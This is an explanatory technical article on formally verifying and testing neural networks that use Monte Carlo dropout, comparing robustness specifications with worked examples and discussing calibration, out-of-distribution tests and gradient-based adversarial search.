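# Verifying neural networks that use Monte Carlo dropout

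## What is Monte Carlo dropout, and what does it mean to verify a network that uses it?

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) is a technique for measuring a neural network's uncertainty. The network runs several times on the same input, each time with a different random selection of its units turned off. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the measure of uncertainty. Verification aims to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in some region, including untested ones. Standard verification methods assume that a network gives one fixed output for each input. Most of the difficulty in verifying an MC-dropout network arises because its output can vary between runs on the same input.

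### Layers, ReLU and softmax

Each layer of a feed-forward network multiplies the previous layer's output vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a nonlinear function to every entry. Each resulting entry is the output of one unit. A common nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0,h)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a classifier, the last layer gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores $y_1,\dots,y_K$ into probabilities, so class $k$ gets probability $e^{y_k}/\sum_j e^{y_j}$.

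Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of verification methods, work with a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU units each, and two class scores:

$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$
$$z_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+3z_2),\quad z_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1+2z_2)$$
$$y_1=z_3,\quad y_2=-2z_3-z_4$$

For the input $(1,-1)$, the first hidden layer outputs 0 and 2, the second outputs 6 and 4, and the final scores are 6 and −16. Softmax then gives class 1 a probability within a billionth of 1.

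Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warn against reading that number as confidence, because a network can return a softmax probability close to 1 even for inputs far from anything in its training data. Their paper, *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave MC dropout its name.

### Dropout

Dropout began as a training method for reducing overfitting. A network overfits when it learns chance features of its training data along with the real patterns, and large networks are prone to this. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, date dropout to 2012, and Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) gave the fullest early account in *Dropout*. For every training example, dropout draws a mask, which is a vector of zeros and ones with one entry per unit. Each entry is 1 with a fixed probability $p$, independently of the others. The training step multiplies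 the units' outputs by the mask, so a unit with a zero contributes nothing to the next layer for that example. This keeps units from depending on particular other units being present. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues got an error of 1.35% with dropout, compared with about 1.60% for the best comparable networks without it.

The number $p$ is the keep probability. Much of the literature instead quotes the dropout rate, $1-p$, and some papers use $p$ for that rate. A keep probability of 0.5 worked well for hidden units across many tasks, while the best value for input units was usually nearer 1.

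When half the units are silenced, the next layer receives on average half its usual input. One way to correct for this is to multiply the weights by $p$ after training, when all the units are active. Another is to divide the surviving outputs by $p$ during training and leave the trained weights unchanged. Labach and colleagues note that the two have the same effect. The numerical examples below use the second.

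Fixing one mask leaves an ordinary deterministic network, called a *sampled network*. If $n$ units have a mask entry, there are $2^n$ sampled networks, all sharing the same weights. The standard practice after training is to run the full network once, with nothing dropped, instead of averaging the outputs of all $2^n$, to save computation. Srivastava and colleagues present this as an approximation that works well in practice. It gives the correct average input to the next layer, but not the correct average after that input passes through further ReLUs and a softmax.

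### Running the network T times

MC dropout does without the substitute and goes back to the masks. Draw $T$ masks $m_1,\dots,m_T$ at random, run the network once with each, and average the softmax outputs:

$$\bar p_T(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x;m_t)\big)$$

We write $f(x;m)$ for the class scores on input $x$ under mask $m$. The *finite-pass prediction* is the average of these scores over $T$ passes, each with a randomly sampled mask. As $T$ grows, it approaches the *mean prediction*, the exact average over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities. The keep probabilities determine these weights, and the resulting distribution over masks is the *dropout distribution*. Users measure uncertainty by the standard deviation of the $T$ outputs or a related quantity, such as the share of passes that disagree with the most frequently predicted class.

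The little network above shows how far apart these numbers can be. Put a mask entry on each of its four hidden units, with a keep probability of 0.5, and there are 16 equally likely sampled networks. On the input $(1,-1)$ all the signal passes through $z_2$. Eight of the masks remove $z_2$, and two more keep it but remove both $z_3$ and $z_4$. In those ten cases both scores are zero and class 1 gets a probability of 0.5. In the other six it gets practically 1. The mean prediction is therefore $11/16$, about 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The full network, run once, gives 1.00. (Nobody trained this network with dropout, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and nothing about real accuracy.)

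Gal and Ghahramani tested MC dropout on a trained LeNet, a small image classifier, with dropout at a rate of 0.5 before its last layer. They fed it twelve images of a handwritten 1, each rotated further than the last, and ran 100 passes per image. The predicted class was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two, and 7 for the rest. For images in the middle of the series, the softmax outputs varied between passes over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, which a single pass would not have shown. They suggest sending such inputs to a person, which one might want when sorting letters by zip code or running a nuclear power plant. In a second experiment, they extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The full network, run once, predicted a senseless value and gave no indication of uncertainty. MC dropout's average was also wrong, but its standard deviation was large.

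They used 1,000 passes to draw their plots but thought far fewer would give a reasonable estimate, and showed an example with ten. Current practice is in that range. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) uses 50. Its classifier looks at small telescope images and decides whether a new point of light is a real event, such as a supernova, or an artefact of the image processing. MC dropout lowered the calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.0633 to 0.0405. An ensemble of 50 separately trained networks had a calibration error of 0.0535, although it did better than MC dropout on another standard score, the log-likelihood. The best results came from two jointly trained networks with MC dropout running on both. MC dropout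 is appealing because one training run can give as many different predictions as needed.

### Why the spread might mean uncertainty

Randomly dropping units makes a network's outputs vary. It isn't obvious why that variation should track the network's uncertainty, and the usual explanation is Bayesian.

A Bayesian treatment uses a probability distribution over a network's weights instead of a single set of weights. It starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior distribution. Predictions then average over the posterior. When plausible settings give different predictions, the data are not enough to determine which is right. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) calls this epistemic uncertainty, which more data can in principle remove,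 and distinguishes it from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the data that collecting more will not reduce.

For a neural network nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference is one way round: pick a simpler family of distributions and tune its parameters until it lies as close as possible to the posterior, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). Gal and Ghahramani pick a family in which the random weight matrix of layer $i$ is

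$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i)$$

with $M_i$ an ordinary matrix that training adjusts and $z_i$ a random vector of zeros and ones. A zero in $z_i$ wipes out a column of the matrix, which is the same thing as dropping a unit. So drawing weights from this distribution just is drawing a mask.

The quantity to minimise then combines the average misfit to the training data over random masks with a penalty for distance from the prior. We estimate the misfit with a single random mask per training example and approximate the penalty, which reduces to a penalty on squared weights. The result is the loss that people were already minimising when they trained with dropout and weight decay. On this account, training with dropout is approximate Bayesian inference, and masks drawn at test time stand in for draws from the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability model over functions.

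Researchers disagree about how well MC dropout estimates uncertainty. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested it and five other methods on synthetic data and found that none of the deep-learning methods consistently became less certain far from the training data. Verification can proceed without settling this because the engineer sets the dropout distribution, so it is known exactly.

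### Dropping units or dropping weights

Everything so far drops units. Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013), in *Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect*, proposed dropping individual weights instead. Leaving out biases and rescaling, Labach and colleagues write the two side by side as

$$\text{unit dropout: } y=\phi(Wx)\circ m\qquad\qquad \text{weight dropout: } y=\phi\big((W\circ M)x\big)$$

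where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, $m$ is a vector and $M$ a matrix the size of $W$. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs that means 100 random bits in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

The difference matters for proofs because it determines which units share randomness. Under unit dropout, a dropped unit vanishes for every unit of the next layer, so the inputs to those units vary together. Under weight dropout, each unit of the next layer has its own random bits, so the layer's outputs are statistically independent given fixed inputs. This makes an average much easier to handle. According to Gal and Ghahramani, the Bayesian argument carries over to DropConnect, but a theorem that uses independent weights does not by itself apply to unit dropout, which is what most people mean by "dropout".

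### Verifying a network that has one output

Small changes to an input can flip a classifier's decision. In an example from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, changing one pixel of a dashboard photograph makes a network classify a red traffic light as green. Testing many altered images can find such failures but can't rule them out, because even a small neighbourhood of an image contains more variants than anyone could test.

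Verification treats the neighbourhood as a whole. It needs an *input region*, usually all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of a given input, and a *specification*, the exact property that the outputs must have there. The most common specification is local robustness: for an input $x$ with correct class $y$,

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x')=y\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ within }\epsilon\text{ of }x.$$

A verifier takes the network, the region and the specification and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the property holds whenever it returns "true". It is *complete* if it never returns "unknown" and every "false" corresponds to a real violation. Only soundness is essential, because a "true" from an unsound verifier is no better than a passed test.

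The sound method that needs the least computation is *bound propagation*, which computes a range guaranteed to contain each value inside the network. If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the earlier small network each range over $[-1,1]$, the first hidden unit receives $h=x_1+x_2$, which stays within $[-2,2]$, so its output after the ReLU stays within $[0,2]$. The second unit's output also stays within $[0,2]$. The third unit receives $z_1+3z_2$, which cannot exceed $2+3\cdot 2=8$.

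That bound is correct but loose. The true maximum is 6, because $z_1$ reaches 2 only when $x_2=1$ and $z_2$ reaches 2 only when $x_2=-1$. Plain intervals lose this connection. A better version keeps part of it by trapping each ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit whose input ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$,

$$\alpha h\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(h)\;\le\;\frac{u(h-l)}{u-l}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\in[0,1].$$

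With $l=-2$ and $u=2$ the upper line is $h/2+1$. Substituting it for both first-layer units gives $z_1+3z_2\le 2x_1-x_2+4$, which is at most 7.

Suppose the specification is $y_1\ge y_2$ everywhere on the square. The crude bounds are enough to prove this, because neither $z_3$ nor $z_4$ can be negative, so $y_1\ge 0$ and $y_2\le 0$. On a larger network, the bounds get looser from layer to layer, and the final ranges may overlap even though the property holds. The verifier then has to return "unknown", so bound propagation is sound but incomplete. Complete methods split each undecided ReLU into two cases, input negative or input positive, because the unit is linear in each. With $k$ undecided units, that can mean $2^k$ cases. Branch-and-bound methods use quickly computed bounds to discard many of these early, but the worst case is still exponential.

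### What a random network changes

Local robustness is a property of the network's scores $f(x')$. With dropout, the scores $f(x';m)$ also depend on a random mask $m$, so there is no single output to bound unless the mask is fixed. Different specifications can require the correct answer from every sampled network, from most of them, or from the mean prediction.

Verifying the sampled networks one at a time works for the toy network, which has 16, but the telescope classifier has too many. It is a modest convolutional network with 64, 128 and 256 feature maps in its three convolutional blocks and 64 units in its dense layer. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues apply spatial dropout, which drops whole feature maps, to the blocks and ordinary dropout to the dense layer. The mask therefore has 512 entries, so there are $2^{512}$ possible sampled networks (a 155-digit number), and the deployed system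 uses 50 of them.

Another idea is to treat the mask as an extra input and propagate bounds over all its values. This is sound, but the guarantee must then hold for every mask, however improbable. If dropout covers a whole hidden layer, one possible mask drops every unit in it. The output then no longer depends on the input, so the network cannot correctly classify inputs from two different classes. In the telescope network's dense layer, which has 64 units and a dropout rate of 0.25, this mask has probability $0.25^{64}$, about $3\times10^{-39}$. A guarantee that fails because of such an improbable event is useless, so the proof has to account for the probability of each mask.

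Averaging out the mask at each layer and verifying the single resulting network doesn't work either, because ReLUs and softmax don't commute with averaging. This is the full-network shortcut again, which gave class 1 a probability of 1.00 on the input $(1,-1)$ when the exact average was 0.69. A bound on the mean prediction has to hold at the worst input in the region and weight every mask by its probability.

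## Which property should be guaranteed: that of each sampled network or that of the average?

"Nine in ten sampled networks are right" has one clear meaning for a single image but two possible meanings for a whole input region. It can mean that the same nine in ten networks are right about every image in the region, or that nine in ten are right about each image but which networks are right varies from image to image. Neither statement is about the mean prediction, which an MC-dropout system is meant to report.

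Write $R$ for the input region and $y$ for the correct class, and call a sampled network correct at $x'$ if it gives class $y$ the highest score there. In *per-network robustness* the mask comes first and the inputs second:

$$P_{\text{net}}=\Pr_m\big[\text{the network with mask } m \text{ is correct at every } x'\in R\big]$$

Swapping the order gives *pointwise robustness*, where the input comes first and the mask second:

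$$P_{\text{point}}=\min_{x'\in R}\ \Pr_m\big[\text{the network with mask } m \text{ is correct at } x'\big]$$

*Decision robustness* averages the masks away before comparing the classes:

$$\arg\max_k\ \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{softmax}(f(x';m))_k\big]=y\quad\text{for every }x'\in R$$

Both $P_{\text{net}}$ and $P_{\text{point}}$ are numbers between 0 and 1, which an engineer would compare with a threshold such as 0.99. Decision robustness is simply true or false. (Many papers call $P_{\text{net}}$ "probabilistic safety" or "probabilistic robustness".)

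Suppose an attacker wants a wrong answer and may submit any input in $R$. Under per-network robustness, the attacker sees the mask before choosing the input, while under the other two specifications the attacker knows only the dropout distribution. Knowing the mask can only help the attacker, so $P_{\text{net}}$ should never exceed $P_{\text{point}}$.

To prove the inequality, let $A$ be the set of masks that are correct on all of $R$, and $A_{x'}$ the set of masks that are correct at $x'$. Every mask in $A$ is correct at $x'$, so $A\subseteq A_{x'}$ and $\Pr(A)\le\Pr(A_{x'})$. This holds for every $x'$ in $R$, including the one where $\Pr(A_{x'})$ is smallest, so $P_{\text{net}}\le P_{\text{point}}$. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, state the inequality for all Bayesian neural networks, whose weights are random, as they are under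 MC dropout.

$P_{\text{net}}$ and $P_{\text{point}}$ are equal when there is one input at which every sampled network that fails anywhere in the region fails. When the networks fail at different inputs, the gap can be close to 1. Suppose there are 100 equally likely sampled networks, each wrong only on a small part of the region, and these parts don't overlap. Every network fails somewhere, so $P_{\text{net}}=0$, but at least 99 are right at any input, so $P_{\text{point}}=0.99$.

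### An example with two units

A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to separate all three specifications. The hidden units output $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, and the final layer adds them and subtracts 1. Each unit has its own mask entry, with a keep probability of 0.5. On the region $-1\le x\le 1$ neither ReLU ever cuts anything off, and dividing by the keep probability doubles whatever survives, so the score is

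$$s(x;m)=-1+2m_1(1+x)+2m_2(1-x).$$

There are two classes, and a positive score is correct. The probability of the correct class is the sigmoid of the score, $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is what softmax reduces to for two classes with scores $s$ and 0. The four masks are equally likely:

| Mask $(m_1,m_2)$ | Score | Correct where | Probability at $x=-1$ | at $x=0$ | at $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
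| (0,0) | $-1$ | nowhere | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (1,0) | $1+2x$ | $x>-1/2$ | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| (0,1) | $1-2x$ | $x<1/2$ | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| (1,1) | $3$ | everywhere | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Average | $1$ | | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Only the mask that keeps both units is correct on the whole region, so $P_{\text{net}}=1/4$. Three masks are correct between $-1/2$ and $1/2$, and two are correct elsewhere, so $P_{\text{point}}=1/2$.

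The mean score is 1 at every input. The mean probability of the correct class is

$$\bar p(x)=\tfrac14\big[\sigma(-1)+\sigma(1+2x)+\sigma(1-2x)+\sigma(3)\big].$$

As $x$ moves from 0 towards 1, $\sigma(1+2x)$ rises and $\sigma(1-2x)$ falls. The sigmoid is steepest near zero, and $1-2x$ is always closer to zero than $1+2x$, so the second term falls faster than the first rises. By symmetry, the mean probability also falls as $x$ moves from 0 towards $-1$. It therefore peaks at 0.671 in the middle and is lowest at the two ends, at 0.611. Since this minimum is above one half, the mean prediction is correct everywhere and decision robustness holds.

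No input in the region makes the mean prediction wrong. But an engineer who computed only $P_{\text{net}}$ would learn that an attacker can break three out of four sampled networks, and might well scrap the model.

Decision robustness can also be the harder property to satisfy. Suppose 60% of the sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 at every input, and the other 40% give it 0.01. Then $P_{\text{net}}=0.6$, but the mean probability is $0.6\times0.51+0.4\times0.01=0.31$. The mean prediction is wrong everywhere because the incorrect networks are much more confident than the correct ones.

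Deriving a guarantee for the average from the sampled networks requires knowing how confident the correct ones are. Wicker and colleagues give a bound that uses this confidence. Let $q$ be the probability that a sampled network gives class $y$ a probability above $t$ at every input in $R$. Then the mean probability of class $y$ is at least $tq$ throughout $R$, because a fraction $q$ of the masks contribute more than $t$ and the rest contribute at least zero. The same argument can fail for raw scores, which may be negative. With $t=0.9$, any $q$ above 0.56 keeps the mean above one half. The bound can be very loose. In the two-unit example, with $t=0.95$ and $q=1/4$, it is 0.24, while the true minimum is 0.61.

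A lower bound on the mean probability of class $y$ also limits how many sampled networks can be wrong at any one input. A sampled network that is wrong at $x'$ gives $y$ a probability of at most one half there. If the mean is at least $c$ at $x'$, then at least a fraction $2c-1$ of the masks must produce networks that are correct there. A certificate that the mean stays above 0.9 therefore implies $P_{\text{point}}\ge0.8$. It implies nothing about $P_{\text{net}}$, because the 100 networks that each fail on a separate sliver could have a mean of about 0.99 at every input even though none of them is correct on the whole region.

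### Why the average is over probabilities and not scores

In the two-unit example, the mean score is the constant 1, which is also the score of the full network with nothing dropped, so bounding it would have been trivial. The mean probability was harder to bound, and at every point in the region it is lower than 0.73, the sigmoid of the mean score.

Decision theory gives a reason for using the mean softmax output, although it is harder to verify. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) assign a loss of 1 to a wrong class and 0 to the right one, and look for the guess with the smallest expected loss. If each sampled network's softmax output is read as the probability of each class given that mask, the overall probability of class $k$ is the mean softmax output for $k$. Guessing $k$ has an expected loss of one minus that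 mean, so the best guess is the class with the highest mean softmax output.

Averaging the scores (logits) before applying the softmax can pick a different class from averaging the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the first class's score minus the second's is 10 under one mask and $-2$ under each of the other three. The mean difference is 1, which favours the first class. But the mean probability of the first class is only 0.34, because a softmax output can't exceed 1 and the one extreme mask therefore can't offset the other three. A certificate for the mean score can be correct and still not guarantee the prediction of a system that averages probabilities.

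A different loss changes the best decision and therefore the property to verify. In regression, the best prediction is the mean output, without a softmax, if the loss is squared error, and the median output if it is absolute error. When some mistakes are worse than others, the best decision depends on whether the mean probability exceeds a threshold. For example, if missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is best to report the disease whenever its mean probability exceeds 0.1, so the verifier has to show that this probability stays above 0.1 throughout the region.

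### A general form for the specification

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, write properties of this kind in one format. The authors, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, treat a random network $\phi$ as a map from a distribution over inputs to a distribution over outputs. The user supplies a set $\mathcal P_0$ of input distributions and a functional $\psi$, a rule that turns a whole output distribution into one number. The specification is

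$$\psi\big(\phi(p_0)\big)\le 0\quad\text{for every }p_0\in\mathcal P_0.$$

An ordinary input region fits this format if each point $x'$ becomes the distribution $\delta_{x'}$ that puts all its probability on $x'$. Robust classification is then one condition for every wrong class $j$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\phi(\delta_{x'})}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j-\mathrm{softmax}(s)_y\big]\le0\quad\text{for all }x'\in R.$$

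The paper prints this difference with the sign reversed, which would require the correct class to be no more probable than any other. The version above matches the paper's surrounding text and is the same as decision robustness, except that it allows ties.

The other main instance concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a network that reads digits. No class is correct there, and the desired behaviour is low confidence in all of them. With a confidence threshold $p_{\max}$ the condition is

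$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\phi(p_0)}\big[\mathrm{softmax}(s)_k\big]-p_{\max}\le0\quad\text{for every class }k\text{ and every }p_0\in\mathcal P_0.$$

The threshold has to be at least one divided by the number of classes, since the probabilities sum to 1. Here $\mathcal P_0$ can contain random inputs, such as an OOD image plus sensor noise whose exact distribution is unknown, and the guarantee has to hold for every noise distribution in the set. If the condition holds at each individual point, it holds for any noise confined to those points, because an average can't exceed its largest value. The reverse isn't true, so a user who knows something about the noise may be able to prove the guarantee for that noise even when the condition fails at some individual points.

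In the 2023 paper, Wicker and colleagues showed both kinds of guarantee on traffic signs, using a Bayesian network without dropout that classifies images as speed-limit or warning signs. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, they proved that the mean probability of the correct class stays at or above 0.81 when each pixel value changes by at most 2/255. For a nonsense sign, they proved that neither class reaches 0.75 under changes of the same size.

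The choice between sampled networks and the average matters most for properties that require low confidence. Suppose the two-unit network must keep the probability of each class below 0.7 on OOD inputs. The mean prediction passes, since it never gives either class more than 0.671. But at $x=0$ all four sampled networks fail: three give the first class 0.73 or more, and the one with both units dropped gives the second class 0.73. Both $P_{\text{net}}$ and $P_{\text{point}}$ for this property are zero, so a specification that checks sampled networks one by one would count this network as a complete failure. Yet the mean has low confidence because the sampled networks disagree, which is the effect that people use MC dropout to get.

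Pointwise robustness also fits the general format, with $\psi$ equal to the required probability minus the probability of a correct output. Per-network robustness doesn't, at least not directly, because it depends on whether the *same* mask is correct at two different inputs, and this can't be determined from the separate output distributions at those inputs. In the two-unit example, half the masks are correct at $x=-1$ and half at $x=1$, but those proportions aren't enough to determine that only one mask is correct at both.

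### The case for each side

Early work studied individual sampled networks. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) considered the probability that some input in the region moves a sampled network's softmax output by more than $\delta$ from its output at a test input $x^*$. One minus that probability is a form of per-network robustness. They argued for this measure because it describes the random network itself, independently of any decision procedure for turning its outputs into actions. They studied three kinds of Bayesian neural network, including MC dropout.

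Their measure depends on whether a sampled network's output changes across the region, not on whether it is correct. In the two-unit example, with $x^*=0$ and $\delta=0.2$, the mask that drops both units counts as robust because its output never changes, but that output is wrong everywhere. The measure is therefore 1/2, while the probability of being correct on the whole region is 1/4. They also define a variant in which the class label is drawn at random from the softmax probabilities. This variant gives low safety wherever the network assigns similar probabilities to several classes, even if its outputs hardly change across the region.

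In 2020 Wicker and colleagues, a group that shares many members with Cardelli's, kept the same order of mask and input but allowed any safe set of outputs that linear inequalities can describe. This covers correctness as well as stability.

Berrada and colleagues objected that this is the wrong target for the way people use such networks. They argue that the prediction is in practice an average over sampled weights, so it is enough for the averaged prediction to satisfy the constraint, and they call this setting "less restrictive and more practical". The claim that it is more practical is convincing for any system that averages its passes, but whether it is less restrictive depends on the property being verified. The formula they print beside the claim is pointwise robustness with a minimum probability, which is less restrictive than per-network robustness by the inequality proved above.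 In their experiments, however, they verify the mean softmax. That requirement is not always less restrictive, since the network with the 60/40 split satisfies a per-network requirement of 0.6 while its mean prediction is wrong.

By then the Oxford group was moving towards using both. Wicker's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, compares the two properties on a posterior of five classifiers. Three of them, with a combined probability of 0.66, are correct on the whole region around a test point. Of the other two, one is wrong throughout the region and one is wrong in part of it. The decision boundary of the averaged classifier doesn't touch the region, so the decision is robust even though $P_{\text{net}}$ is only 0.66. The thesis concedes that one cannot tell from a per-network figure such as 0.513 whether an adversarial example exists for the model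 as deployed. But it considers the figure useful for choosing between models, since a higher value means that the posterior puts more probability on robust networks.

The 2023 paper by Wicker and colleagues defines both properties and computes bounds for each. Research on per-network robustness continued with *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024), which seeks tighter lower bounds on that property.

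### Matching the property to the system

Decision robustness is the natural property to guarantee for a classifier that averages many passes and acts on the result. Wicker points out that testing such a classifier with a separate adversarial input for each sampled network exaggerates the danger, because a real attacker submits one input and every sampled network processes it. A fair test therefore also targets the average, by searching for the single input that damages it most.

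A controller that acts on a single pass never computes an average, so a proof about the average guarantees little about its next action. If it draws a fresh mask for each action, pointwise robustness is the relevant measure, and it has to be very high. With $P_{\text{point}}=0.999$ and 1,000 actions, the guaranteed probability of getting all of them right is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37.

If the controller instead draws one mask at the start and keeps it for the whole run, the relevant probability is $P_{\text{net}}$. With $P_{\text{net}}=0.999$, the probability of a run without errors is at least 0.999, however long the run, provided the inputs stay inside the region. Per-network robustness should also be guaranteed when an attacker can learn the mask before choosing an input, for example because the software starts from the same random seed every time.

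It is less clear which property to guarantee when detecting unfamiliar inputs. A system that flags an input when its highest mean probability is low needs an upper bound on the mean softmax, as in the OOD condition above. But Wicker and colleagues (2023) treat the mean softmax as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data. For epistemic uncertainty, which should be high on unfamiliar inputs, they suggest checking that $P_{\text{net}}$ is low for every class, so that the sampled networks do not nearly all choose the same class.

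This is a sensible check on disagreement at a single input, but it can mislead over a region. If all the sampled networks are identical and their decision boundary runs through the region, none of them assigns the same class to the whole region. $P_{\text{net}}$ is then zero for every class and the check passes, even though the networks agree at every input and MC dropout would report zero spread.

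## What does testing an MC-dropout network show, and where does it stop?

Testing works on networks of any size and needs little special mathematics. But a test covers only a limited number of inputs and masks, while decision robustness concerns every point in a region and the exact average over all masks.

### Accuracy and calibration on held-out data

The basic test uses held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, tested a classifier that sorts simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They put one dropout layer, with a rate of 0.1, before the last layer of a standard image network and averaged 100 passes per image. The system classified all 248 test images correctly.

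A clean result like this puts a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is $q$, the chance that $n$ independent trials all succeed is $(1-q)^n$. This falls below 5% once $q$ exceeds

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

so $n$ clean trials bound the failure rate by about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For 248 images the bound is 1.2%. Getting it down to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

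Each trial here is one image from the source with 100 fresh masks. The 1.2% is therefore an upper bound on how often the 100-pass system fails on images from that source, provided the test images are an independent sample of it. The bound does not apply to photographs of a real minefield. Running 100 passes on each of 248 images does not give 24,800 independent trials, because the passes on one image all share that image. Running 3,000 passes on a single image with no failures would bound the share of bad masks at 0.1%, but only for that image.

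None of this proves a claim about every point in a region. Suppose the mean prediction is wrong on a millionth of the region's volume. Ten thousand points drawn at random from the region have about a 1% chance of hitting the bad part, so the test will almost certainly miss it. The robustness claim is still false, and an attacker needs only one bad point.

Calibration tests have the same limit, since they also average over a test set. Grefsrud and colleagues point out that typical inputs dominate a calibration score computed over the whole set, so outliers hardly affect it. Their experiment used points in a plane as inputs, with the true class probabilities known everywhere. MC dropout was reasonably well calibrated where most of the data lay, within 20 or 30 units of the centre, depending on the dataset. At 80 to 120 units from the centre, it gave one class a probability of about 1, with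 a spread of about 0.

A tester who forgets to switch dropout back on after training tests the full network instead of the networks that dropout samples. In the two-unit example, the full network has a score of 1 at every input and gives the correct class a probability of 0.731. It passes any accuracy test on the region, and a search for bad inputs has no slope to follow because the score is constant. With dropout on, one mask in four fails on every input. The full network isn't one of the four sampled networks, because rescaling raises the score to 3 when the mask keeps both units.

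Switching the whole network back to training mode can make the output for one test image depend on the other images in its batch. This happens because many image networks contain normalisation layers, which in training mode rescale each image using the batch's statistics. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found leaked batch statistics in the code behind an earlier robustness claim. They advise testers to freeze the normalisation layers and leave dropout on.

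### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

A test of OOD detection mixes familiar inputs with inputs from another dataset and checks whether the network is less certain about the unfamiliar ones. One common method ranks all the inputs by uncertainty, rejects the most uncertain fraction $r$, and measures accuracy on the rest, counting every unfamiliar input as an error. The *average selective accuracy* is the mean of this accuracy over all values of $r$.

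With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and a classifier that gets every familiar one right, a perfect detector rejects all the unfamiliar inputs first. Its accuracy is $0.5/(1-r)$ until $r$ reaches one half, and 1 from then on, which averages to 84.7%. The worst possible detector rejects all the familiar inputs first and averages 15.3%, and rejecting at random gives 50%. (Feng and colleagues put the two extremes at 87.5% and 12.5%, which would be right if the accuracy changed along a straight line.)

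MC dropout did well by this measure in their tests. A network trained on MNIST digits scored 83.9% when half the test inputs were clothing images from FashionMNIST, another standard dataset. The result applies to those two datasets and the 100 masks used for each prediction. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) observe in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods, that training data cannot realistically cover every situation. Neither can a set of unfamiliar test inputs. An attacker can also alter an unfamiliar input until it no longer raises the network's uncertainty.

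### Searching for the worst input

An adversarial test deliberately searches for an input that makes the network fail. The usual method starts from a test input and computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change most increases the network's error. It takes a step in that direction, moves back into the allowed region if the step has left it, and repeats. Each step uses the exact gradient on an ordinary network, but with dropout on, the gradient depends on the mask.

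An attacker starts at $x=0.5$ in the two-unit example and wants to lower the mean probability of the correct class. This mean is lowest at the ends of the region, and from 0.5 it falls to the right. At each step, the attacker draws one mask and moves the input a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the sampled network's probability. The mask that keeps only the first unit moves the input left, and the mask that keeps only the second moves it right. The other two masks give no direction because their scores are constant. Left and right moves are equally likely, so the input follows a random walk.

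Averaging over masks before each step fixes this. At $x=0.5$ the slope of the correct-class probability is 0.21 under one mask, $-0.50$ under another, and zero under the remaining two. The average is $-0.07$, which points the right way, but the standard deviation between masks is 0.26. Averaging $k$ random masks divides that noise by $\sqrt k$, which leaves about 0.08 for ten masks and 0.03 for a hundred. Ten are often enough in practice, since an attack takes many steps and the errors partly cancel. (A gradient through one known mask is the right tool for testing per-network robustness, where the attacker sees the mask first.)

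Researchers learned this from defences that proved weaker than they looked. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven appeared strong because their gradients were misleading. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One of the six resembled dropout in that it silenced units at random, with probabilities that depended on the size of each unit's output. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at every step and reduced the defence's accuracy to 9% when each pixel could change by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, and to zero at 0.031.

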